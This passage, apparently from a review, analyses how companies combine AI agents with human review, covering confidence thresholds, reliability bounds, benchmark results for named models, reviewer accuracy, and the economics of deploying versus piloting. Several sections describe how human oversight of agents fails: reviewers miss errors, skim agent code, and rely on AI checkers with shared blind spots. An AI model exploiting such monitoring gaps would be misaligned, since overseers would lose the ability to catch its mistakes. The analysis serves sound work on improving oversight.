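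Suppose an agent is right in 80% of cases and reviewers in 95%. The agent's confidence is above the threshold in 70% of cases, and it is right in 92% of those. If people review the other 30%, the joint reliability is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 92.9%. If the agent's confidence carried no information, the accepted cases would be right only 80% of the time, and the company would have to send 86 cases in 100 to a person to reach 92.9%. The agent's overall accuracy is the same in both scenarios, so the 56 reviews saved per 100 cases come entirely from its confidence, which tends to be higher when it is right.

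More review can also increase errors. The refund agent gets 2% of requests wrong. If the staff get 3% wrong, having them decide every request afresh raises errors from 200 a month to 300. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent reports low confidence on 1,000 requests, and that these contain 120 of its 200 errors. If the staff decide only those requests, they make 30 errors. The accepted requests contain another 80, so the total is 110 and the joint reliability is 98.9%. This is better than the agent or the staff alone, and it takes 83 hours of review.

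That result holds only if the staff are as accurate on the doubtful requests as on the rest. If they get 10% of the doubtful ones wrong, the monthly total is 180 errors, and the 83 hours of review make very little difference.

### Why an estimate above the target isn't enough

If a company requires 76% reliability and its policy's true reliability is 75%, the policy will still score 76% or more by luck in about a third of 375-case tests. Chatrath and colleagues therefore compare the target with the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest reliability compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, here 95%. For a test without failures, the 3/n rule gives this bound. With 375 cases and a target of 76%, a policy has to score close to 80% to pass, and a policy whose true reliability is below 76% will pass at most one time in 20.

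The cases have to be new because a policy can do well by luck on the cases used to choose it. Someone who tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the one that meets the target with the least human review will tend to pick one that works unusually well on those cases. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, only 46% of policies chosen just to meet the target on the first half of the cases passed on the held-out half. When the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target on the first half, 95% passed. A company whose policy fails can't adjust it and retest it on the same held-out cases, because it would then be fitting the policy to them as well.

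High reliability targets require far more than 375 cases. If the retailer requires 98.5% and its agent and staff together fail on 4 of 375 held-out requests, the estimated reliability is 98.9%, but the lower bound is only about 97.6%, which is too low to pass. If the true reliability is 98.9%, the retailer needs roughly 2,500 cases, about a week's requests, for a 50% chance of passing.

### Sixteen systems in a clinical audit

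Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of medical audits also developed at Scale AI. In each case, an agent gets a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent looks up the evidence, applies the clinical standard, answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence as a percentage.

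The researchers tested 16 systems and assumed that clinicians would get 90% of referred cases right. The table shows six of the systems at a target of 76%. The success rates and discrimination scores are from the first half of the cases, and the other columns are from the held-out half.

| System | Success rate alone | Discrimination | Share reviewed | Joint reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
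| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GLM-5.2 was the only one of the 16 systems that failed, although it would look like the best choice from the estimates alone. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen only 41 of the 375 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only because clinicians would review every case. It used only five different confidence values, so there were few possible thresholds, and none of them worked.

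The paper's main example is the middle pair, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their accuracy differs by only 0.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. The authors attribute this to Sonnet's better discrimination.

The two systems may not be as evenly matched as that suggests. Adding up the appendix's verdict-by-verdict results for the held-out cases gives a success rate of 75.2% for Sonnet 5 and 69.3% for GPT-5.4. Over all 750 cases the gap is nearly three points. The researchers set the thresholds on the first half of the cases, where the systems tied, so discrimination probably explains much of the difference in review. But a company that chose the system needing less review would also be choosing the more accurate one.

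Less review than 29.6% could have worked for Sonnet 5. A looser policy, which the researchers had chosen for a target of 71%, sent 12.0% of the held-out cases to clinicians and had a lower bound of 78.3%, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would do this well. The extra review results from the five-point margin and from confidence values too coarse for a finer threshold.

A target of 76% is modest. It allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, and the best agents come within half a point of it with no review. At 80%, Sonnet 5 needs 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needs 59.2%. At 85%, every system needs more than 90% review, almost entirely because of the set-up. The five-point margin raises the 85% target to 90%, the success rate the researchers assumed for clinicians, so accepting almost any case from an agent lowers the average below 90%. Judged by the estimate alone, without the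 margin, Sonnet 5 reached 85% with 29.6% review.

The amount of review needed also depends on what the company counts as a failure. In about 22% of the runs, the agent's investigation had a serious flaw, sometimes even though its verdict was correct. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, average review across all systems and targets rose from 53% to 70%. The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 shrank from 9.6 points to 5.3.

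#### A cruder rule did about as well

The researchers also tried sending every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a clinician, whatever the agent's confidence, and using the confidence threshold only for the rest. This slightly reduced the average review rate, from 53.0% to 48.9%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The rate fell because those verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for a yes or a no.

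This helps a retailer whose agent reports 95% confidence in everything. If the records show that the agent does badly on gift-card orders, sending all of them to staff may work as well as a threshold. The retailer would have to keep checking the rule, though, because it would still send gift-card orders to staff after a new model could handle them.

These results come from one workflow, in which a person steps in only after the agent has finished. A refund desk can work the same way if the payment system holds each refund until the software has applied the policy. The results are weak evidence about tasks in which people approve or correct steps along the way, because each correction changes what the agent does next. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that ordinary benchmarks leave out something they need to measure. In the paper's favor, it reports that the cruder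 rule succeeded, even though this weakens its case for using confidence.

### An estimate before there is an agent

READY needs a working agent and a few hundred cases with known answers. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) tries to estimate the trade-off between autonomy and review before there is a working agent, using only a company's records of how it handled past cases.

They sort each moment in a past case into a situation. At a refund desk, one might be "order found, paid by card, over $100". For each situation they count what happened next, and measure how varied the next steps were by their entropy:

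H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of times that a particular step came next. If the same step always followed, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally common steps give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. If employees approved 95% of requests in some situation and refused 5%, it is 0.29 bits.

The software sends a step to a person if the situation has fewer than 50 past examples, if its entropy exceeds a limit, or if a lot of money is at stake. A company can vary the entropy limit to see how many steps its staff would handle at each setting.

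Pal and Bhattacharya applied this to a multinational company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases and 1.6 million events such as recording an invoice or changing a price. They distinguished 668 situations by the latest event, the type of item, the value, whether a person or software had acted, and how the company verified the invoice. Only 4.6% of events fell in situations with fewer than 1,000 examples, but 12.5% of transitions were combinations of a situation and a next step with fewer than 1,000 examples. An agent has to choose the next step, and a company with many records of a situation may have few records of some of the decisions made in it.

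With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could be completed without one. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%, so software could handle about half the steps, but about 93% of cases would still need a person for at least one step.

They then simulated an agent that learned from the earliest 80% of cases and always took the most common next step. They tested it on the remaining 50,347 cases.

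| Entropy limit | Steps sent to a person, per case | Cases completed correctly, forecast | Cases completed correctly, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 35.4% | 45.2% |

The forecasts were too low because they multiplied the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent. In the records, a case that started on a routine path tended to stay on it.

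In the actual results, tightening the limit from 2 bits to 1.5 raises correct completions by 6 percentage points. If a human step costs $4 more than an automated one, this adds about $3 per case, or about $51 for each extra correct case.

These percentages are not forecasts for a real agent, because the simulated agent is only a table of what was usually done. It counts as wrong whenever it departs from the past record, even if another order of steps would have been fine. It also can't read the details of a case. If a refund desk approves 80% of requests and refuses 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits, but a language model that reads the customer's message and the policy may find most of those decisions easy. A language model may also handle a routine situation incorrectly. I expect the method to be most useful for finding where a company's records are thin or its past decisions inconsistent, so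 that the company can begin somewhere else.

### How good do the reviewers have to be?

Pal and Bhattacharya count every step sent to a person as correct. Chatrath and colleagues assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed the referred cases. When they lowered the assumed accuracy to 80%, average review rose from 53% to 76%, and 311 of 496 policies sent every case to a person. They also report a break-even reviewer accuracy for each system, the lowest at which the frozen policy would still pass. It is 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could measure its own clinicians' accuracy and compare it with these figures.

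The referred cases are also the hard ones. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on only 61 of the 111 cases it would have passed to clinicians, or 55%. If reviewers see the agent's answer first, their success rate depends on two habits:

h = p × k + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the agent's success rate on the reviewed cases, k is the share of its right answers that reviewers leave unchanged, and d is the share of its wrong answers that reviewers correct.

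*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of k and d. In the study, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged research tasks completed by Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. When the display showed a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. When it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they correctly judged 65% of the wrong answers and 100% of the right ones.

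In the example of the 80% agent, the agent is right on 52% of the 30 cases sent for review. With the flowchart figures, the reviewer's accuracy h would be 0.52 × 0.92 + 0.48 × 0.39 = 67%, and with the list it would be 83%. The joint reliability would be 84.4% with the flowchart or 89.4% with the list, compared with 92.9% if the reviewer were right 95% of the time. In the clinical audit, the flowchart figures would put h at about 68%, which is roughly Sonnet 5's break-even point and far below GPT-5.4's.

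These figures are illustrative, because the rates come from a dozen people and three questions per display, and each display had different questions. Clinicians checking records in their own field may do much better. The calculation also assumes that anyone who spots an error can correct it, which tends to overstate how well review works. In an earlier study by the same team, the agent guessed a child's ticket price for an aquarium in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

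### Why people miss an agent's mistakes

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart, which drew attention to the plan and away from its execution, did worst. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display and tested it on 12 people. These participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than before. A company that measured only review time would therefore have overrated the new display.

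Experts checking other people's work miss a lot too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes trials in which scientists reviewed papers containing deliberate errors.

In one trial that this 2026 survey cites, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training helped only a little.

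Reviewers also check less when they expect to find nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently prompted language models, checked drafted briefs. When the reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were faulty but the true share was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When they were told the true share, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came from a lack of effort rather than skill.

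Human reviewers may not behave the same way, but psychologists have found that people miss rare things more often than common ones when searching for them. An employee who checks a random 1,000 of the refund agent's decisions will encounter about 20 errors, or one every four hours at five minutes a case. The 1,000 doubtful requests in the earlier example would contain 120, or one every 42 minutes. A good threshold therefore also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert.

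#### Too little time, too much to read

The required review time is the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one needs. If the staff have less time than that, they must skip cases or hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. At the refund desk, 1,000 reviews of five minutes take 83 hours. If January's returns double the number of reviews and the retailer hires no extra staff, each request gets two and a half minutes, and the h it measured in the autumn no longer applies.

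Longer tasks make this worse. A refund involves three or four steps, which an employee can read in full, but a coding agent may change dozens of files. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Few of them watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many skimmed the changes, or treated a sensible plan or passed tests as evidence that the code was right. Some found agents' code slower to check than their own because they hadn't written it. Each correction also gave them more to read, since the agent might have changed other parts of the program too.

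Review habits varied widely. One developer read and approved every line. Another shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and judged that the lines "looked legit". Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each habit is. But some experienced people with good tools did take shortcuts, which a formula with a fixed h doesn't account for.

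The developers partly addressed this by giving agents small tasks whose results they could test separately. This keeps each review short, but it saves less time than a more independent agent would.

A second model can also save reviewers' time by checking the first. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. But models share errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose votes were worth only about two independent ones.

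### Measuring the reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A retailer's refund desk can beat that average by sending staff only the cases they handle better than the agent, but the retailer has to find out which cases, if any, those are.

The organization could plant wrong decisions among the real ones and count how many the staff catch, though *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. A slower method is to have senior employees decide a sample of the reviewed requests again, without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's. Hiding the agent's answer from the first reviewers too would keep them from relying on it too much, but they would have to decide each request from scratch.

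Suppose the retailer requires 98.5% and accepts 9,000 requests a month with 80 errors among them. The staff then have to get 93% of the 1,000 doubtful requests right. If the senior employees check 200 of those and find that the staff decided 186 correctly, the estimate is 93%, but the lower bound is about 89%. Even if every other figure were certain, the retailer could claim only 98.1% joint reliability. To claim 98.5%, it would have to check a larger sample and get a better result, or find reviewers who make fewer mistakes.

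## When does it pay to deploy at once, run a pilot or wait?

Collecting a larger sample or finding better reviewers takes time, and until the agent goes live, the retailer's staff handle every refund by hand. If the agent saves $4 per request after running costs, and each failure costs $100 for the refund and the work of correcting the mistake, then a 2% failure rate costs an average of $2 per request. The agent's net saving is then $2 per request, or $20,000 a month, so a two-month delay costs $40,000.

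If the retailer spends those two months on tests and repairs that halve the failure rate, the agent will be worth $3 a request. The extra $10,000 a month pays back the $40,000 after four months of use. In general,

months of use to pay back = T × (s − fL) / (gL)

where T is the delay in months, s the saving per request, f the failure rate, L the cost of a failure and g the reduction in the failure rate. The number of requests cancels out, so a small shop and a large one get the same answer. But the formula leaves out the cost of the tests and repairs themselves. If these cost $30,000, the retailer needs another three months to recover it, and a shop with a tenth of the traffic needs another thirty.

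The result depends heavily on the cost of a failure, which companies seldom know precisely.

| Cost per failure | Agent's value per month now | Cost of a two-month delay | Months of use to pay it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 12 |
| $100 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 4 |
| $150 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 1.3 |
| $200 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The agent also has to stay in service long enough to make up for the delay. If the supplier releases a model with a 1% failure rate three months after the delayed launch, the retailer would have got the improvement anyway, so it never recovers the full cost of the delay.

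### Why not improve the agent while it runs?

The retailer could also start at once and make the same repairs during the first two months of live use. It would earn $20,000 in each of those months and $30,000 a month afterwards, which is $40,000 more in total than if it delayed. The live agent would fail about 400 times in the two months, and the engineers could learn from every failure that someone noticed.

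The best reason to delay is therefore the risk of harm that nobody can undo, since a lower failure rate isn't reason enough. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer can apologize and pay a week later, and the $100 covers that. But if the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer can't undo the disclosure by switching the agent off.

Suppose the tests would find a flaw that, if left unfixed, has a 5% chance each month of causing a $1 million data leak. The expected loss is $50,000 a month, compared with the $20,000 that the agent earns. Running the agent during the two months of repairs would lose $60,000 on average, so the retailer should wait. But if a limit outside the model caps the loss at $75,000, the expected loss falls to $3,750 a month. The retailer should then start at once, so capping the damage can save more time than testing faster.

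Nobody knows whether the 5% in the uncapped version is right. The decision changes at 2% a month, which is one leak in 500,000 requests. By the 3/n rule, the retailer would need 1.5 million tests without a leak to show that the true rate was below that.

### The value of waiting

Installation costs also often can't be recovered. Suppose the retailer would use the agent for twelve months, saving $20,000 a month, but connecting it to the order and payment systems costs $100,000. In two months, the supplier will announce its future prices, which are equally likely to stay the same or to rise enough to wipe out the savings.

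If the retailer installs the agent now, it makes $140,000 in the good case. In the bad case it saves $40,000 before the price rise but loses $60,000 overall, so the average gain is $40,000. If the retailer waits for the announcement, it makes $100,000 in the good case and spends nothing in the bad one, for an average gain of $50,000. Waiting gives up $40,000 in savings, but half the time it avoids wasting $100,000. If the announcement were three months away, installing at once would be better, with an average gain of $50,000 compared with $40,000 for waiting.

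Economists call the ability to delay an investment a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A firm that faces an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should usually demand more than a positive expected profit, because by investing it gives up the option to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) credits this result to work including McDonald and Siegel's article on the value of waiting to invest (1986) and Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

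In the standard version of the theory, the value of the project drifts up and down at random, and the firm should invest once that value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost. Here β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

where r is the firm's discount rate, μ the average growth rate of the project's value and σ its volatility. Tewari illustrates the formula with r = 10% and μ = 2.5% a year. With a volatility of 20%, β is 2.11, and a $100,000 installation should be worth about $190,000 before the firm commits. With a volatility of 40%, it should be worth about $295,000. Even without any volatility the hurdle is $133,000, because the value grows while the firm waits. These multiples are too high for a refund agent, since the theory assumes that the opportunity and the project both last forever.

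A retailer that waits also sees only what becomes public without its involvement, such as prices and new models, so it won't find out how the agent performs with the retailer's own customers.

### Adding a pilot to the choice

A pilot is a limited trial that a company can abandon at a bounded cost. Tewari compares it with deploying at once and waiting, using a model with two dates. An index that combines capability, price and reliability measures the quality of the AI on the market. The index is m₀ today and M at the second date, and M is unknown today. The company's own ability to use AI is k₀. In each period, a company that runs the system earns A × k × m, where A is the importance of the task. Installing the system costs I, which the company can't recover.

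The three choices are worth

deploy: Ak₀m₀ − I + δA(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(E[M] − m₀)]

pilot: −p + δE[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

wait: δE[max(Ak₀M − I, 0)]

A company that deploys at once starts earning money immediately and learns d from live use, but its installed system then gains only a share ρ of any progress in the AI on the market. A company that runs a pilot pays p, earns nothing from it and learns ℓ. After a pilot or a wait, the company sees M and installs the system only if that is profitable, so both formulas take the larger of the profit and zero. The discount factor δ reduces the value of later money.

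In this example, A, k₀ and m₀ are 1, I is 2, δ is 0.9, d is 0.1, ℓ is 0.3 and p is 0.1, and M is equally likely to be 1 or 2. With ρ = 0.3, a company that deploys at once earns 1 and pays 2. In the next period it expects to earn 1.1 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 1.265, which is worth 1.14 today, so deploying is worth 0.14. Waiting is worth 0, because even the better AI would earn only 2, the cost of installing it. After a pilot, the better AI would earn 2.6, a profit of 0.6. Half of that, discounted and less the cost of the pilot, is 0.17, so the pilot is slightly better than deploying at once. With ρ = 0.8, deploying at once is worth 0.39 and is clearly better. The two options are worth the same at ρ = 0.36.

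The first row of the table has these results, and the others change the outlook for AI progress.

| Possible values of M | Deploy, ρ = 0.3 | Deploy, ρ = 0.8 | Pilot | Wait | Deploying wins if ρ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, equal chance | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 (three in four) or 3 (one in four) | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 or 2.5, equal chance | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

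In the second row, the average M is still 1.5 but the outcomes are further apart. Greater uncertainty leaves the value of deploying unchanged but raises the value of a pilot and of waiting, because a company that hasn't installed anything can benefit from a very good M and ignore a bad one. In the third row, progress is faster in either case. The value of every choice rises, but at ρ = 0.3 the pilot's rises twice as much as deployment's. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox", since better prospects for AI can be a reason to put off installing it.

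A pilot beats waiting only if it costs less than the learning is worth, which is 0.27 in this example. Tewari stresses that the learning must still be useful after a change of model. A retailer that collects 300 gift-card cases with correct answers during its pilot can test any later agent on them. If it spends the pilot perfecting instructions for a particular model, it may have to start again when the model changes. If the pilot in the example yields learning of 0.25 instead of 0.3, it is worth slightly less than deploying at once when ρ = 0.3.

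The retailer can raise ρ by keeping its policy text, tools and test cases separate from the model, so that it can replace the model without rebuilding the rest. The cost of retesting the agent after each change would still lower ρ. Tewari models this kind of flexibility as free but acknowledges that it can make a system slower and more complicated.

#### What the model leaves out

The payoffs don't include harm from failures. Only the installation cost is irreversible in the model, so it can't represent a leaked address or a deleted database. The harm could be added by hand. At ρ = 0.8, deploying beats the pilot by 0.22, so an expected first-period loss of more than 0.22, about a fifth of that period's earnings, would reverse the result.

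The model includes competitors only as a fixed cost of delay. In the example with ρ = 0.3, a cost of just over 0.03 makes deploying at once better than running the pilot. The model also assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, but the refund desk would run one largely because it doesn't know how often the agent fails.

Having only two periods also matters, because a company that installs the system at the second date has just one period to earn back the cost. If the second period were worth twice as much, the share ρ at which deploying becomes the best choice would rise from 0.36 to 0.64.

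Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. Advice to start pilots early suits a firm that invests in the companies selling them. However, anyone can check the algebra, and the paper presents its numbers as illustrations, not estimates of real costs. The model is more useful for showing which facts would change a decision than for making the decision itself.

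### Does competition reward firms that skip the checks?

If a rival deploys without checking, a careful company may lose business while it tests. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this pressure will grow. Computing power keeps making it cheaper to have agents do a task, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They call this range of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone" and argue that deploying unchecked agents there becomes "privately rational", because the company keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. They attribute the early success of chatbots and short pieces of code to people being able to check the output in seconds.

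At the refund desk, for example, checking a request takes about as long as handling it, so a full check would use up the whole $4 saving and prevent at most $2 of losses. A retailer that checks everything would be $20,000 a month worse off than a rival that checks nothing. If each failure also costs customers $150 in time and money that they never recover, the total expected harm is 2% × $250 = $5 per request. The check would then be worth its cost to the retailer and its customers combined, but the retailer would still have no reason to pay for it.

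This depends on two premises, that checking is expensive and that someone else bears much of the harm.

#### Is checking too expensive?

The retailer can check only the requests on which the agent reported low confidence. In the earlier example, there were 1,000 of these, and they contained 120 errors. The expected loss on each request is $12, so a $4 check pays for itself if reviewers catch a third of the errors and add none of their own. Catalini and colleagues' argument is strongest for work where nothing indicates which results are doubtful.

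Software companies offer the best evidence of what happens when agents' output outgrows the reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before merging it into the product.)

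Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. So this company did reduce its human checks when they became a bottleneck, even though it would suffer much of the damage from its own faulty code.

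The measured damage was small. Reversals of merged changes did not rise as a share of the total, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measures miss unnoticed defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code.

Recorded review is even rarer in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and its counts imply that people reviewed only about 16%. The share people reviewed is probably higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

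Companies might avoid the bottleneck by having AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. Using another supplier's product as the checker might help, but it is rare in public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that an AI product from a different family had reviewed 45,000 identifiable agent-written pull requests, only about 1.6% of the total.

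#### Does someone else bear the harm?

A retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds bears much of the harm the agent causes, since it still owes customers whatever the agent wrongly denies them. The premise that companies escape much of the harm they cause is more convincing for the model's supplier, whose contract may limit its liability to a year's fees, and for losses so large that the company responsible would go bankrupt before paying them.

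Catalini and colleagues propose better tools for monitoring agents and liability rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause. Either would change the refund calculation. If the retailer had to compensate customers for the other $150, its expected loss would rise to $5 per request, and the $4 check would be worthwhile. A tool that halved the time a check takes would cut the cost of the check to $2, which equals the retailer's own expected loss per request.

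The role of competition itself is largely untested. In the study by He and colleagues, the pressure came from a management target, and neither that study nor the GitHub figures compare companies that face strong rivals with those that face weak ones.

### What has speed yielded so far?

The cost of delay depends on how much an agent would really have earned, and most of the evidence on this comes from programming.

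According to He and colleagues, the company with the doubling target reached it in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two methods designed for gradual adoption gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

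The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company placed no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, where AI helped most. In code from before 2022, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

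More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to follow the gains from AI tools from the first lines of code to finished products. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. The increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

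The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions packaged for users) rose by 30%. The release figure doesn't include any effect of agents that work alone, because those agents couldn't publish releases themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the human work needed at each stage, such as testing and reviewing. They fit a model in which a stage's output depends on the material it receives and on human effort. If the material increases by a factor x and human effort stays the same, the standard form of such a model with their best-fit values gives an increase in output by a factor of

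y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the material raises output by about 43%. Even with unlimited material, output can't rise by more than 59%, because people can't process it faster. Agents that take over some of the later work raise this limit, and the measured gains from agents in the middle stages were indeed larger than the model predicts from faster code-writing alone.

It is less clear how much AI-written changes slow down reviewers. In the study by He and colleagues, such changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because developers give some agents simpler tasks. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written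 code, while He and colleagues found no increase.

The gains shrink further when the software reaches the public. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months on the Apple, Android or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which would include a refund agent.

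A retailer should therefore be cautious about the $4 saving. If it keeps paying the same staff for the first few months, or they spend half the saved time answering complaints, the real saving might be $2 a request. Failures would cancel that out, so a two-month delay would cost nothing.

### Do early adopters keep a lead?

There is more reason to start early if a company gets better with practice. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI. In the month-by-month estimates, output was 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and twice its pre-AI level after nine. If practice explains the rise, someone who started nine months later would still have all of that improvement to make.

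But early users may have been better developers to begin with. At this company, they produced far more than their colleagues before adopting AI. The analysis accounts for lasting differences of this kind, but productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so higher output could be the cause of more practice rather than the result.

The AI models also improved during the same months. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The increase in their output first shrank and then leveled off, even as they gained experience, but it rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same during the period studied, showed no later increase. The researchers conclude that better models, rather than practice, explain most of the growth.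 This makes a lasting advantage from early adoption less likely, since late adopters get the new model too. It also suggests that these coding tools have a high ρ, because their users benefited from the new model without a costly reinstallation.

He and colleagues found that output still rose with accumulated use when they compared developers only with colleagues in the same month. This comparison removes the effect of any improvement that helped everyone equally, so practice may play some part, but it doesn't remove the effect of improvements that helped heavy AI users more. Their attempt to measure the effect of each new model also failed, because a made-up release date in August 2025 produced as large an effect as the real dates did.

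Comparisons between countries give a little more evidence against a lasting lead. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that the country's lead over others is shrinking. But this measures how much people use AI, and a country could lose its lead in use while its companies kept an advantage in skill.

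The cost of delay depends on why the agent improves. Suppose the refund agent's net value rises from $1 to $3 a request over nine months, and the retailer plans to use it until a fixed date. If the rise comes from the staff's growing experience, starting two months late means two fewer months at the full $3, a loss of $60,000. If it comes from better models, the retailer misses only the first two months, when the agent is worth little more than $1 a request, and loses about $20,000. Evidence from developers who adopted Claude Code early points toward the lower figure. Even with a better model, though, a retailer would still have to work out some things for itself, such as which refunds to review and how to fix its old systems.

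## What do companies and AI laboratories do in practice?

Companies that already use agents have mostly made them easier to predict by giving them little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover those 20 agents and 86 systems from the survey, all in regular use or in a pilot.

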